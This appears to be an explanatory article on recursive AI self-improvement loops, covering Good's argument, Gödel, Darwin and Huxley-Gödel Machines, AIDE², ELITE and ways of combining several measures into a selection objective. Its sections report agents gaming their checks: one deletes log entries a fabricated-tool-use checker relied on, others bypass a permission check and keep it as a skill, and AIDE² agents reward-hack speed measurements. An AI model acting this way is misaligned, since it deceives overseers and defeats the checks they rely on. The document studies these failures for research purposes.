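# Single-score and multi-objective selection in recursive AI self-improvement

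## Self-improvement loops and what their objectives decide

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better successors, which then help build the next ones. In practice, people build it as a loop in which a model or an engineer proposes a changed version of an AI system, tests measure it, and a rule determines whether to adopt it. The version that is kept becomes the starting point for the next round. Together, the tests and the rule define what counts as "better", which is the loop's objective. Some loops reduce the objective to a single score. Others keep several measurements separate for at least part of the process, which is called multi-objective selection.

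### Good's argument

The idea is decades older than any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its familiar form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. There he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same in turn, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

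In this argument, Good says little about what the machines would be designing towards, though he was aware of the problem. In 1959 he had written that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings". In a 1962 discussion he considered that a selfish machine might not design its own replacement, and proposed letting such a machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. In the 1966 essay he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

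Self-improvement can involve a whole development process, not only a single program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, one that can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research operation, including its people, and distinguishes automation from "closure", which is how much of a potential gain survives the development process and reaches the next system. Closure is low in a highly automated workflow if its outputs keep failing their tests, and it can be high in a laboratory full of people if they check and adopt AI contributions efficiently.

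### The parts of a loop

A coding agent can illustrate one round of improvement. It is a language model inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, control code and checks that let the model act, in this case by reading files, editing them and running programs.

1. The version currently in place is the incumbent.
2. A proposer produces a candidate, a changed version that has not yet won acceptance. The proposer can be another model, the agent itself or a human engineer, and it usually works from records of where the incumbent failed. The change might be a tool that edits three lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file.
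3. An evaluator measures the candidate. It can be a test suite, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a learned judge or a person.
4. A gate turns the measurements into a decision. The simplest gate accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent.
5. Later rounds inherit what the gate let through. Either the accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent, or it joins an archive, a stored set of past versions from which later candidates may start.

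Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, reduce a round of self-improvement to candidate generation, selection and commitment, which they compare with variation, selection and inheritance in biology. They do not assume that an accepted change is an improvement. Commitment matters because, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) notes, a change becomes the starting point for later behaviour only if later versions inherit it. If an agent finds a fix during one task and then forgets it, the next round starts without that fix.

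Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so today's self-improvement loops use tests instead, and the changes they keep depend on what those tests measure.

### What the loops change, and who checks

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), the broadest survey of this work, covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them first by what the system improves. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during deployment, where a system revises its answers, adjusts its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for the task at hand, or edits its own harness and stored skills. Another 340 cover training, where a model generates some of its own data or rewards and the gains persist in the weights. In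 318 papers, the system improves the evaluator. Another 139 are about automating AI research, including the search for better training recipes, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

Those proportions represent the field less accurately than they seem to. The authors ran a second search aimed partly at evaluator papers because their first had found too few. They also classified papers largely by keyword rules, and work inside AI companies appears only where the companies publish it.

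The survey's other axis is who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the improvement signal is automatic, while people audit outcomes and control deployment. A closed loop generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall into the second category. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, is a typical case from industry. It diagnoses errors and retrains models automatically, but a new model reaches customers only after passing evaluation and deployment gates. The system in the survey closest to a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds with no human in the loop, though people had specified the objective and the space of changes to search.

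That division of labour is common. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists who supplied what in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. Humans supplied the first agent, its two tools, the archive procedure, the rule for choosing parents, the benchmarks and the sandbox, while the AI supplied the changes.

In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which can also change the criteria. They also rank evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, tests and other feedback from running code, learned judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. Demonstrated gains tend to be stronger where the evaluator is stronger, though they present this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

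### Repeated and recursive improvement

If a loop's proposer works in round 100 exactly as it did in round 1, the system has improved repeatedly, which may be all that anyone wanted from it. Improvement is recursive in the stricter sense when the system also becomes better at improving. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky already made this distinction in his early writing on self-improving AI, where he held that a system's capacity to improve had to grow as well as its performance on tasks.

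According to Sunehag (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *From Grind to Grasp*, a system shows recursive gain when the successor it helps build needs less work than it did to make the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one successor to the next. Speed is a poor guide to whether this is happening, because progress can accelerate in calendar time when more people and machines join the effort, even if each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last.

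An agent that gets better at writing code also gets better at editing its own code, because the two tasks call on much the same skill. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this does not hold in other domains. Learning to write better poetry, for example, does not teach an agent to modify itself. They therefore made the part of the agent that writes the modifications editable too. They evolved agents on paper review and robotics tasks, then moved them to a new domain, grading olympiad mathematics solutions, and found that nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred modifying part. This is fairly direct evidence that the modifying part had become better at improving agents, but it comes from finite benchmarks with a frozen underlying model and a fixed evaluation procedure. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the improvement accelerates itself.

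A development process can also repeat without getting better at improving models. In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, a study from Meta, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on coding problems three times in a row, each time starting from the previous result, and compared five methods of choosing the next round's training settings. With four of the five, the best score in the third round was lower than in the first. They call the underlying failure "scientific amnesia", meaning that the pipeline keeps updating the model but retains no lessons about how to train it. The evidence is thin, because the main comparison ran only once per method, the rounds used problems of different difficulty, and a follow-up with up to three runs per method found no statistically significant difference between them. The distinction between improving a model and learning how to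 improve one does not depend on these results.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) show in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that growing gains from round to round cannot establish whether the improver has become better, because the system and its improver change together within a run. Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, both scoring zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later gain will be 0.7 larger even though the later improver is no better. To find out whether the improver has become better, researchers need a swap test, in which they give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce.

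Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claim a better improver and 23 of the 26 report some related comparison, but only 4 compare earlier and later improvers from identical starting points at a matched budget. The count of 4 is approximate, because two separate codings of the comparisons often disagreed about whether the budgets matched. In another survey of the field, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating improvement.

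### One score or several

A self-improvement loop, whether repeated or recursive, needs a standard for comparing versions. Suppose the designers of a coding agent care about working code, security and cost, and measure all three for the current version and three candidates. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Tasks solved | Patches without security flaws | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
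| Incumbent | 60% | 90% | $2.00 |
| Candidate A | 66% | 92% | $1.80 |
| Candidate B | 75% | 80% | $1.90 |
| Candidate C | 64% | 91% | $2.10 |

Each row is a vector, a list that keeps the measurements separate. One version Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If every measure is defined so that higher is better, x dominates y when xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i and xⱼ > yⱼ for at least one j.

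Candidate A dominates both the incumbent and C. C does not dominate the incumbent, because it costs ten cents more per task, though many people would accept that trade. B solves many more tasks than A but leaves more security holes, so neither dominates the other. A and B make up the Pareto frontier, the set of versions that no other version dominates.

Dominance does not determine whether A or B should be the next incumbent. A scalar objective does, because it expresses the goal as one number and so ranks any two candidates. A formula that turns several measurements into such a number is called a scalarisation. If the score is the percentage of tasks solved plus the percentage of secure patches, minus ten points per dollar, A beats B by 140 to 136. If solved tasks count double, B wins by 211 to 206. The agents are the same in both cases, but the second formula values a working patch more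 highly relative to a secure one. Someone has to judge how much each is worth, even if they don't notice doing so.

All three columns are also proxies, or measurable stand-ins for the true objective. The designers' true objective is software that works, resists attack and is worth its price. A security scanner finds only the kinds of flaw its developers thought of. A candidate can raise its security score by writing safer code or by writing flaws that the scanner misses, and the table would look the same in either case. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent earned a perfect score for avoiding fabricated tool use by removing the log entries that the checker relied on.

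### Where the objective acts

The objective first affects which changes the loop proposes. In *Hyperagents*, the part that writes modifications (the proposer) has access to earlier evaluation results. If the records for our coding agent list failed tests but contain nothing on security, the proposer has little besides those failures to guide it, and it may never produce a candidate with much better security for the gate to accept. Adding a security check at the end of such a loop can block bad changes, but it doesn't help the proposer find good ones unless the proposer receives the results.

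The selection objective determines which changes a self-improvement loop keeps. Gong and colleagues describe two coding agents that find the same way to bypass a permission check. The first gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The second stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high task score and uses the skill again. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks without checking for permission violations may keep favouring such changes, but a security check during selection can block them.

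The third effect is on what later rounds build on, which can differ from what the loop keeps. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. The system uses the benchmark score when it picks the next parent. A higher score raises an agent's chances of being picked, and already having many children lowers them. A weak agent can therefore stay in the archive indefinitely and leave few descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent's potential by the performance of its descendants, because an agent's own benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well its line will improve. Later rounds can also inherit bad changes. In Gong and colleagues' example, a later model that trains on the second agent's workflows may pick up the permission shortcut without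 encountering the original problem.

A higher score does not always mean a better system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the score that candidate c receives during development as r(c) = u(c) + e(c), where u(c) is the quantity a claim of improvement is about and e(c) is error. They take u(c) to be the candidate's expected score on a reference set of tasks. A gate that compares r can accept a candidate because u rose or because e did. Even a real rise in u helps only to the extent that the reference tasks reflect what the designers want, which the equation does not address. The grid in the 1,250-paper survey does not address it either, since both of its axes take the objective as given.

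A system's scores can improve without the system getting better at its task. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test did not change. In a robotics study they also cite, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

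## How current systems propose, test and adopt successors

Self-improvement loops differ in what test, if any, a change must pass before later versions build on it. The tests used by the systems below include a mathematical proof, a single benchmark score, and the performance of an agent's descendants. The most recent system uses no task score.

### Proof as the gate

The strictest test belongs to the Gödel machine, the theoretical design from which several later systems take their names. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, while the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever people know about the environment, and a utility function. A typical utility function is

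u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

which is the expected sum of all rewards r from the present until the machine's life ends at time T, given the machine's state s and the state of its environment, Env. The proof searcher generates replacement programs and looks for a proof that switching to one of them immediately gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches, even if the new program overwrites the proof searcher.

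A machine that leaves its code unchanged keeps searching, so the value of doing so includes any better rewrites it might find later. A change that brings a quick gain but rules out a larger one therefore fails the test. Schmidhuber calls this strategy "not greedy" and proves that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal relative to its resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

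The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must miss some real improvements, and one with limited time would miss many more. The guarantee also applies only to u. Schmidhuber allows other utility functions, such as worst-case performance or reward per unit of time, but each is still a single number. If that number omits something the designers care about, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite raises that number.

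### One number and one incumbent

Working systems replace the proof with an experiment. One of the simplest is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2026. A coding agent edits one file, the script that trains a small language model, and may not change the code that prepares the data or evaluates the result. Each trial trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on one graphics processor, and then measures the validation loss, the model's error in predicting text it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and otherwise restores the previous version. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the agent runs about twelve trials an hour and reads the history of earlier trials before planning the next one.

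VentureBeat reported an overnight run in which 126 trials lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a longer run, the agent made about 700 trials over two days and found about 20 changes that helped. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy then applied these changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. By Schmid's figures, the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This speed-up is better evidence that the changes help than the falling loss is, because the loop had selected them by their effect on short runs of a smaller model.

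Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. For that round, he told the agent to draw ideas from another project on fast GPT-2 training, and it produced new architectural components as well as tuned settings. So a person had improved the proposer between rounds. Within a round, autoresearch repeatedly improves a training script, but the process is clearly not recursive, because the agent that proposes the edits gains only a longer history to read.

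The gate in autoresearch rejected about 97% of the trials during the long run. Some of the rejected edits may have been useful in combination with a later one, but the gate could not detect this because it compared each edit individually with the incumbent.

### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every agent that still works in an archive. It started from a single coding agent, which was built around a fixed language model and had two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from the archive, used the logs of the parent's benchmark runs to propose one new feature, and had the parent add that feature to its own code.

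The child then worked through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from Python projects, in stages. It first attempted 10 tasks to show that it could still edit code, and then 50 more. It went on to another 140 only if it had solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive. This staging saves money, although a single run still took about two weeks. It also means that the scores in the archive are based on very different numbers of tasks.

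The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the later gap suggests that the search partly selected for luck or for fit to those 50 tasks.

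Much of the improvement was still real, since it carried over to another benchmark and a newer language model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's share, although it had never seen that benchmark during the search. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, solving 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer language model inside the SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% with the same model.

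Two reduced versions of the system performed worse than the full system. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and early gains tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the most recent agent that still worked, so one bad change made later ones harder.

An archive does not protect against misleading scores. In the experiment on fabricated tool use described earlier, an agent raised its score by defeating the check rather than fixing the behaviour. A falsely high score can do more damage in an archive than an accurate low one because it makes the agent more likely to be chosen as a parent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations.

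### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at modifying itself. If that is wrong, the score picks the wrong parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption by looking at how agents' descendants turned out. They borrow the word "clade" from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants, and define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

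CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over all agents a′ in the clade of a,

where U is the share of tasks that an agent solves. Nobody can observe this while the search is still running, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling test results:

estimated CMP(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a)),

where S(a) and F(a) count the successes and failures of a and all its descendants so far.

In an invented example, agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 8, 9 and 7 of 20. Agent B solves 9 of 20, and its children solve 12, 13 and 14. A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 45%. Pooled across each clade, however, A's rate is 36 out of 80, or 45%, and B's is 48 out of 80, or 60%. The pooled rate is an average, while the definition uses a maximum, but the system tests strong agents more often than weak ones, which pulls the average towards the best members of the clade.

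The system chooses a parent by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new options against using known good ones. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from a distribution based on the record of the agent's clade, then modifies the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so its agents are sometimes chosen. The system separately decides whether to create a new agent or give an existing one another task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even when an older agent looks more promising.

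Wang and colleagues compared their own system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent. All three systems began with the same agent, which solved 40.0% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 20.3% of the Polyglot tasks. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, the agent with the best benchmark result makes the next change in SICA. The correlations measure how well each system's guide for choosing parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself.

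| System | Guide for choosing parents | Correlation, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, SWE-bench | Final score, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Benchmark score | 0.44 | 0.27 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark score | 0.29 | 0.38 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled clade results | 0.78 | 0.63 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

Present performance predicts the capacity to produce good successors, but weakly. The size of the clade measure's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The table's correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without that weighting, the clade measure's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, against 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, though its lead on Polyglot grows. Each correlation also comes from a different tree of agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel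 Machine in final SWE-bench score is only two tasks out of 60.

For 800 task evaluations on Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 347 CPU-hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 2,385. In a larger run with 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from another benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent with the same language model.

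Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with exact knowledge of CMP could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses one unit of budget, and that the Gödel machine's proofs use none. This is a good reason to want to know CMP, but it does not show that the pooled estimate is close to the true value. The objective is still a single number, the share of tasks solved. The system changes only which agents' results count when it picks a parent.

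### Making the improver editable

Selecting better parent agents does not help much if the procedure for proposing changes is poor. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, identifies this procedure as a bottleneck in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A fixed, handwritten step that no agent can edit turns the evaluation results into the instruction telling the agent what to improve.

A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. Both start deliberately simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left, and may change anything in the code. During the runs, meta agents gave themselves a persistent memory and ways of tracking performance across generations.

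On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. This fits the idea that an editable improver adds less in coding, where the skills needed for the task and for self-modification are largely the same. On paper review and robotics, hyperagents clearly outperformed earlier self-improving systems, which struggled outside coding unless people customised them. Zhang and colleagues also found that improvements from one setting could compound when the system continued to improve itself in another.

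A hyperagent can rewrite how it looks for improvements, but people still set the criteria for judging them. In the main experiments, both the evaluation and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Preliminary experiments let the system edit the parent rule too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a related system, changes the evaluation criteria during the search.

### A private grade and a fixed budget

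Most of these systems use coding tasks as a stand-in for skill at improving agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, selected on tasks closer to AI research itself. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some working code, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars, which covers both its language-model calls and the cost of running its programs. It edits the code repeatedly, sees a public score after each attempt and hands in one solution. AIDE² then scores that solution on private data. The agent's grade is the average private score over T tasks:

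g(a) = (1/T) · Σ r(x̂ₜ),

where x̂ₜ is the solution that agent a hands in for task t and r is its private score. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewrite becomes the new incumbent if its grade is the best so far.

The budget is fixed, so an agent can't raise its grade by using more resources. The private data also keep the inner agent from directly optimising the score that determines acceptance. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and harness design.

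In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven were accepted, each replacing the current version, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

Because the loop had selected agents by this grade, Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the incumbent from step 47 and the final incumbent from step 85 on four outside benchmarks. Both later agents beat the starting agent on all four, and the final one matched or beat the human-engineered agent on each. One benchmark involved speeding up progress on a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that the selection tasks did not include.

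The final agent led on only two of the four benchmarks. The agent from step 47 led on the other two, although they scored nearly the same on the weather task. A loop that keeps only the agent with the highest average will discard a predecessor with a lower average even if it is still better on some benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. They had the agents speed up small routines that run on graphics processors. The agents saw only how fast each routine ran in isolation, and the researchers then inserted the routines into real training programs to see how much of the gain survived. Over 38 test cases, the starting agent gamed the measure in 55%, the step-47 agent and the human-engineered agent in 39% each, and the final agent in 32%. The decline is encouraging because the loop had never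 selected agents for avoiding reward hacking, but the final agent gamed the measure in only about three fewer cases than the human-engineered one. It is unclear which rewrites caused the decline. One candidate is an instruction that the final agent adds to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that hidden data will determine the score.

The final agent also includes a patch that is harder to classify. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues describe it as a repair of a broken evaluation, which seems fair. But a candidate also changed the scoring of one of its own tasks, and an agent with the patch can earn a higher grade on that task with the same solutions.

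In the main run of AIDE², a human-engineered outer agent did all the rewriting, using a stronger language model than the inner agents had. The improved agents never took over that role. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) counts improvement as recursive only if the improver uses what it has gained to help produce its own next improvement. The seven accepted rewrites can't establish that AIDE² meets this requirement, because the outer agent stayed the same.

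Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test, which compared the step-47 agent with the human-engineered agent in the outer role. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. Chen, Zhu and Zheng propose a similar swap test, but theirs compares the new improver with its own ancestor instead of a human-designed one. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent. The step-47 agent reached that level in about 20 steps, while the human-engineered agent took about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues regard the result as inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. AIDE² is good evidence for repeated improvement that carries over to new tasks, but it has not shown recursive gain.

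### Greedy replacement, archives and what they accept

AIDE² and autoresearch select greedily, always building on the best version so far. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a single chain of versions sequential and a branching archive a tree. Its third category is the graph, where a new version draws on several lineages. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for instance, compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide a change.

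The argument for archives is that an agent that scores worse than its parent can still have descendants that score better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, the best agent's lineage includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A gate that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage at round 4.

Greedy replacement might have found another good line of agents, and the experiments do not settle whether it would have. The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine without an archive kept the latest working agent even when it was worse than its parent. Greedy replacement would have discarded the worse agent, so the full system's advantage over this version does not show that it would beat greedy replacement. The comparison with SICA is a closer test. The Darwin Gödel Machine finished two tasks ahead out of 60 on SWE-bench, but SICA had stalled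 before using half its evaluations because its prompts exceeded the language model's context limit. On Polyglot, the Darwin Gödel Machine finished 1.7 percentage points ahead but used about four times as much computation.

AIDE² offers some indirect support for exploration. Its starting agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried on a task could descend from one draft. The greedy outer loop ended up with an agent that spreads its effort over five strategies, such as a conservative one and an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps tries to improve its best solution under a different strategy. The final agent also keeps its prompts short, which allows more attempts for the same money, so the change of search policy may explain only part of its success.

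Zhou and colleagues also sort methods by what a change must pass before the system keeps it. They distinguish five acceptance criteria:

- **Artifact validation** checks that the changed part works, for example that it compiles. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits agents to its archive on roughly this basis.
- **Instance result** looks at performance on individual tasks.
- **Benchmark score** looks at performance over a whole set of tasks, as AIDE² does.
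- **Combined metrics** considers several measures. A system called RRSI takes account of performance gains, running cost and noise in the evaluation.
- **No validation** means that the system keeps the change without a separate test, as some systems do when they add entries to an agent's memory.

Some rules judge each case separately and use no weights. Designer-RSI, which revises reusable instructions for agents, accepts a change if at least one replayed case improves and it detects no regression on the others. This is Pareto dominance with each case as its own measure.

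A criterion based only on current scores can reject a change whose value comes later. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent whose searches for research papers keep failing. Its logs do not record the search requests, so it edits the logging code to include them. The searches still fail and the score stays the same, so a gate that requires a higher score rejects the edit. With the edit in place, the next log would have shown a date in the wrong format, which the agent could then have fixed. An archive that admits any working agent would keep the edit, and a clade measure would eventually credit it for the repair. Zhou and colleagues suggest acceptance criteria that count a change's contribution to later improvement, but they do not test one.

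### Improvement without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed the task score from the loop. In each generation of their system, ELITE, a language model reads the current agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness. The system implements each proposal in a separate copy of the current agent. The model then inspects the working copies, judges which mechanisms complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and writes a compatible set of them into one new agent. In one case, the new agent could both read a command's complete output and report whether the command had succeeded, abilities that came from two different copies.

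Scripts still check that each copy compiles and keeps the interfaces it needs, and the combined agent must also pass a short trial of its tool calls and main program. If the combined agent fails, its parent remains the incumbent. None of these checks measures how well an agent solves benchmark tasks.

Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines from the same starting agent with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both systems used results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, to guide their search. ELITE received no benchmark results. All figures are percentages of tasks solved, and the last two rows show altered versions of ELITE.

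| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| Keeps the copy with the best score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| No automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE scored nearly as high on SWE-bench Pro as two score-guided systems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though those two had selected their agents on the same tasks used for the final scores. ELITE took 4.9 hours, the Huxley-Gödel Machine 15.7 and the Darwin Gödel Machine 43.2; the other two each ran about 800 task evaluations. ELITE scored well above both on the two benchmarks that no system had used to guide its search.

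The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 26.7 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro but did not improve on the other benchmarks. Its gains transferred between benchmarks much better in its original 2025 experiment. The starting agent was far weaker then, so it may have had more general faults to fix. The version of ELITE that kept the best-scoring copy similarly scored highest of all on SWE-bench Pro but below the starting agent on Polyglot. That version ran only once, so the exact differences deserve little weight.

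These results are strong evidence that a self-improvement loop can make progress without a task score. ELITE still evaluates its candidates, but it relies on a language model's considerable existing knowledge of what makes a coding agent work, so the result may not carry over to fields where the model's judgement is worse. The automatic checks were essential, since without them the final agents did worse than the starting agent on all three benchmarks.

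A score may also matter more once the obvious improvements have run out. Ren and colleagues later tested each accepted agent from one ten-generation run. The first update had raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. This jump suggests that the model began by adding standard features that the bare agent lacked. Progress was more gradual when they started from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first accepted update, and to 83.3% after the sixth.

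In the DeepSeek run, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse, and the loop had no way to detect the decline. The agent recovered both times and finished at 86.7%, but ten generations are too few to tell whether such losses would accumulate in a longer run.

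## Rules for combining several measurements

Most of the loops described so far select on one number, usually the share of tasks solved. When a loop measures several things, different rules for combining the measurements can pick different agents from the same results. Suppose three new hypothetical coding agents each receive two scores. The first is the percentage of tasks on which an agent's code passes its functional tests, and the second is the percentage on which the code withstands a set of attacks.

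- A = (90, 30)
- B = (55, 55)
- C = (30, 90)

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier.

| Rule | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Highest weighted total | A or C, never B |
| Weighted Tchebycheff | Smallest worst shortfall from an ideal point | B at equal weights |
| Hard threshold | Best on one measure among agents that reach a minimum on the other | B if the security minimum is 50 |
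| Lexicographic order | Best on the top-priority measure, with the next measure breaking ties | A or C, depending on the priority |
| Pareto archive | Keep every undominated agent | All three |
| Joint success | Most tasks with code that both works and is secure | Depends on which tasks each agent passes |

### Weighted sums and non-convex frontiers

A weighted sum multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

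score(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x),

where f₁ to fₘ are the measures, all defined so that higher is better, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. At equal weights A and C score 60 and B scores 55.

B can't get the highest score with any other weights either. If functionality has weight w, A scores 30 + 60w, C scores 90 − 60w and B always scores 55. The scores of A and C add up to 120, so at least one of them is 60 or more.

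A graph with functionality on one axis and security on the other shows why. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the last agent the line touches as it moves outward. The line through A and C passes through (60, 60), and B lies inside it, so whatever the weights, the moving line touches A or C after it has passed B. A frontier with a dent like this is non-convex. If B were at (65, 65), there would be no dent, and B would win whenever functionality had a weight between about 0.42 and 0.58.

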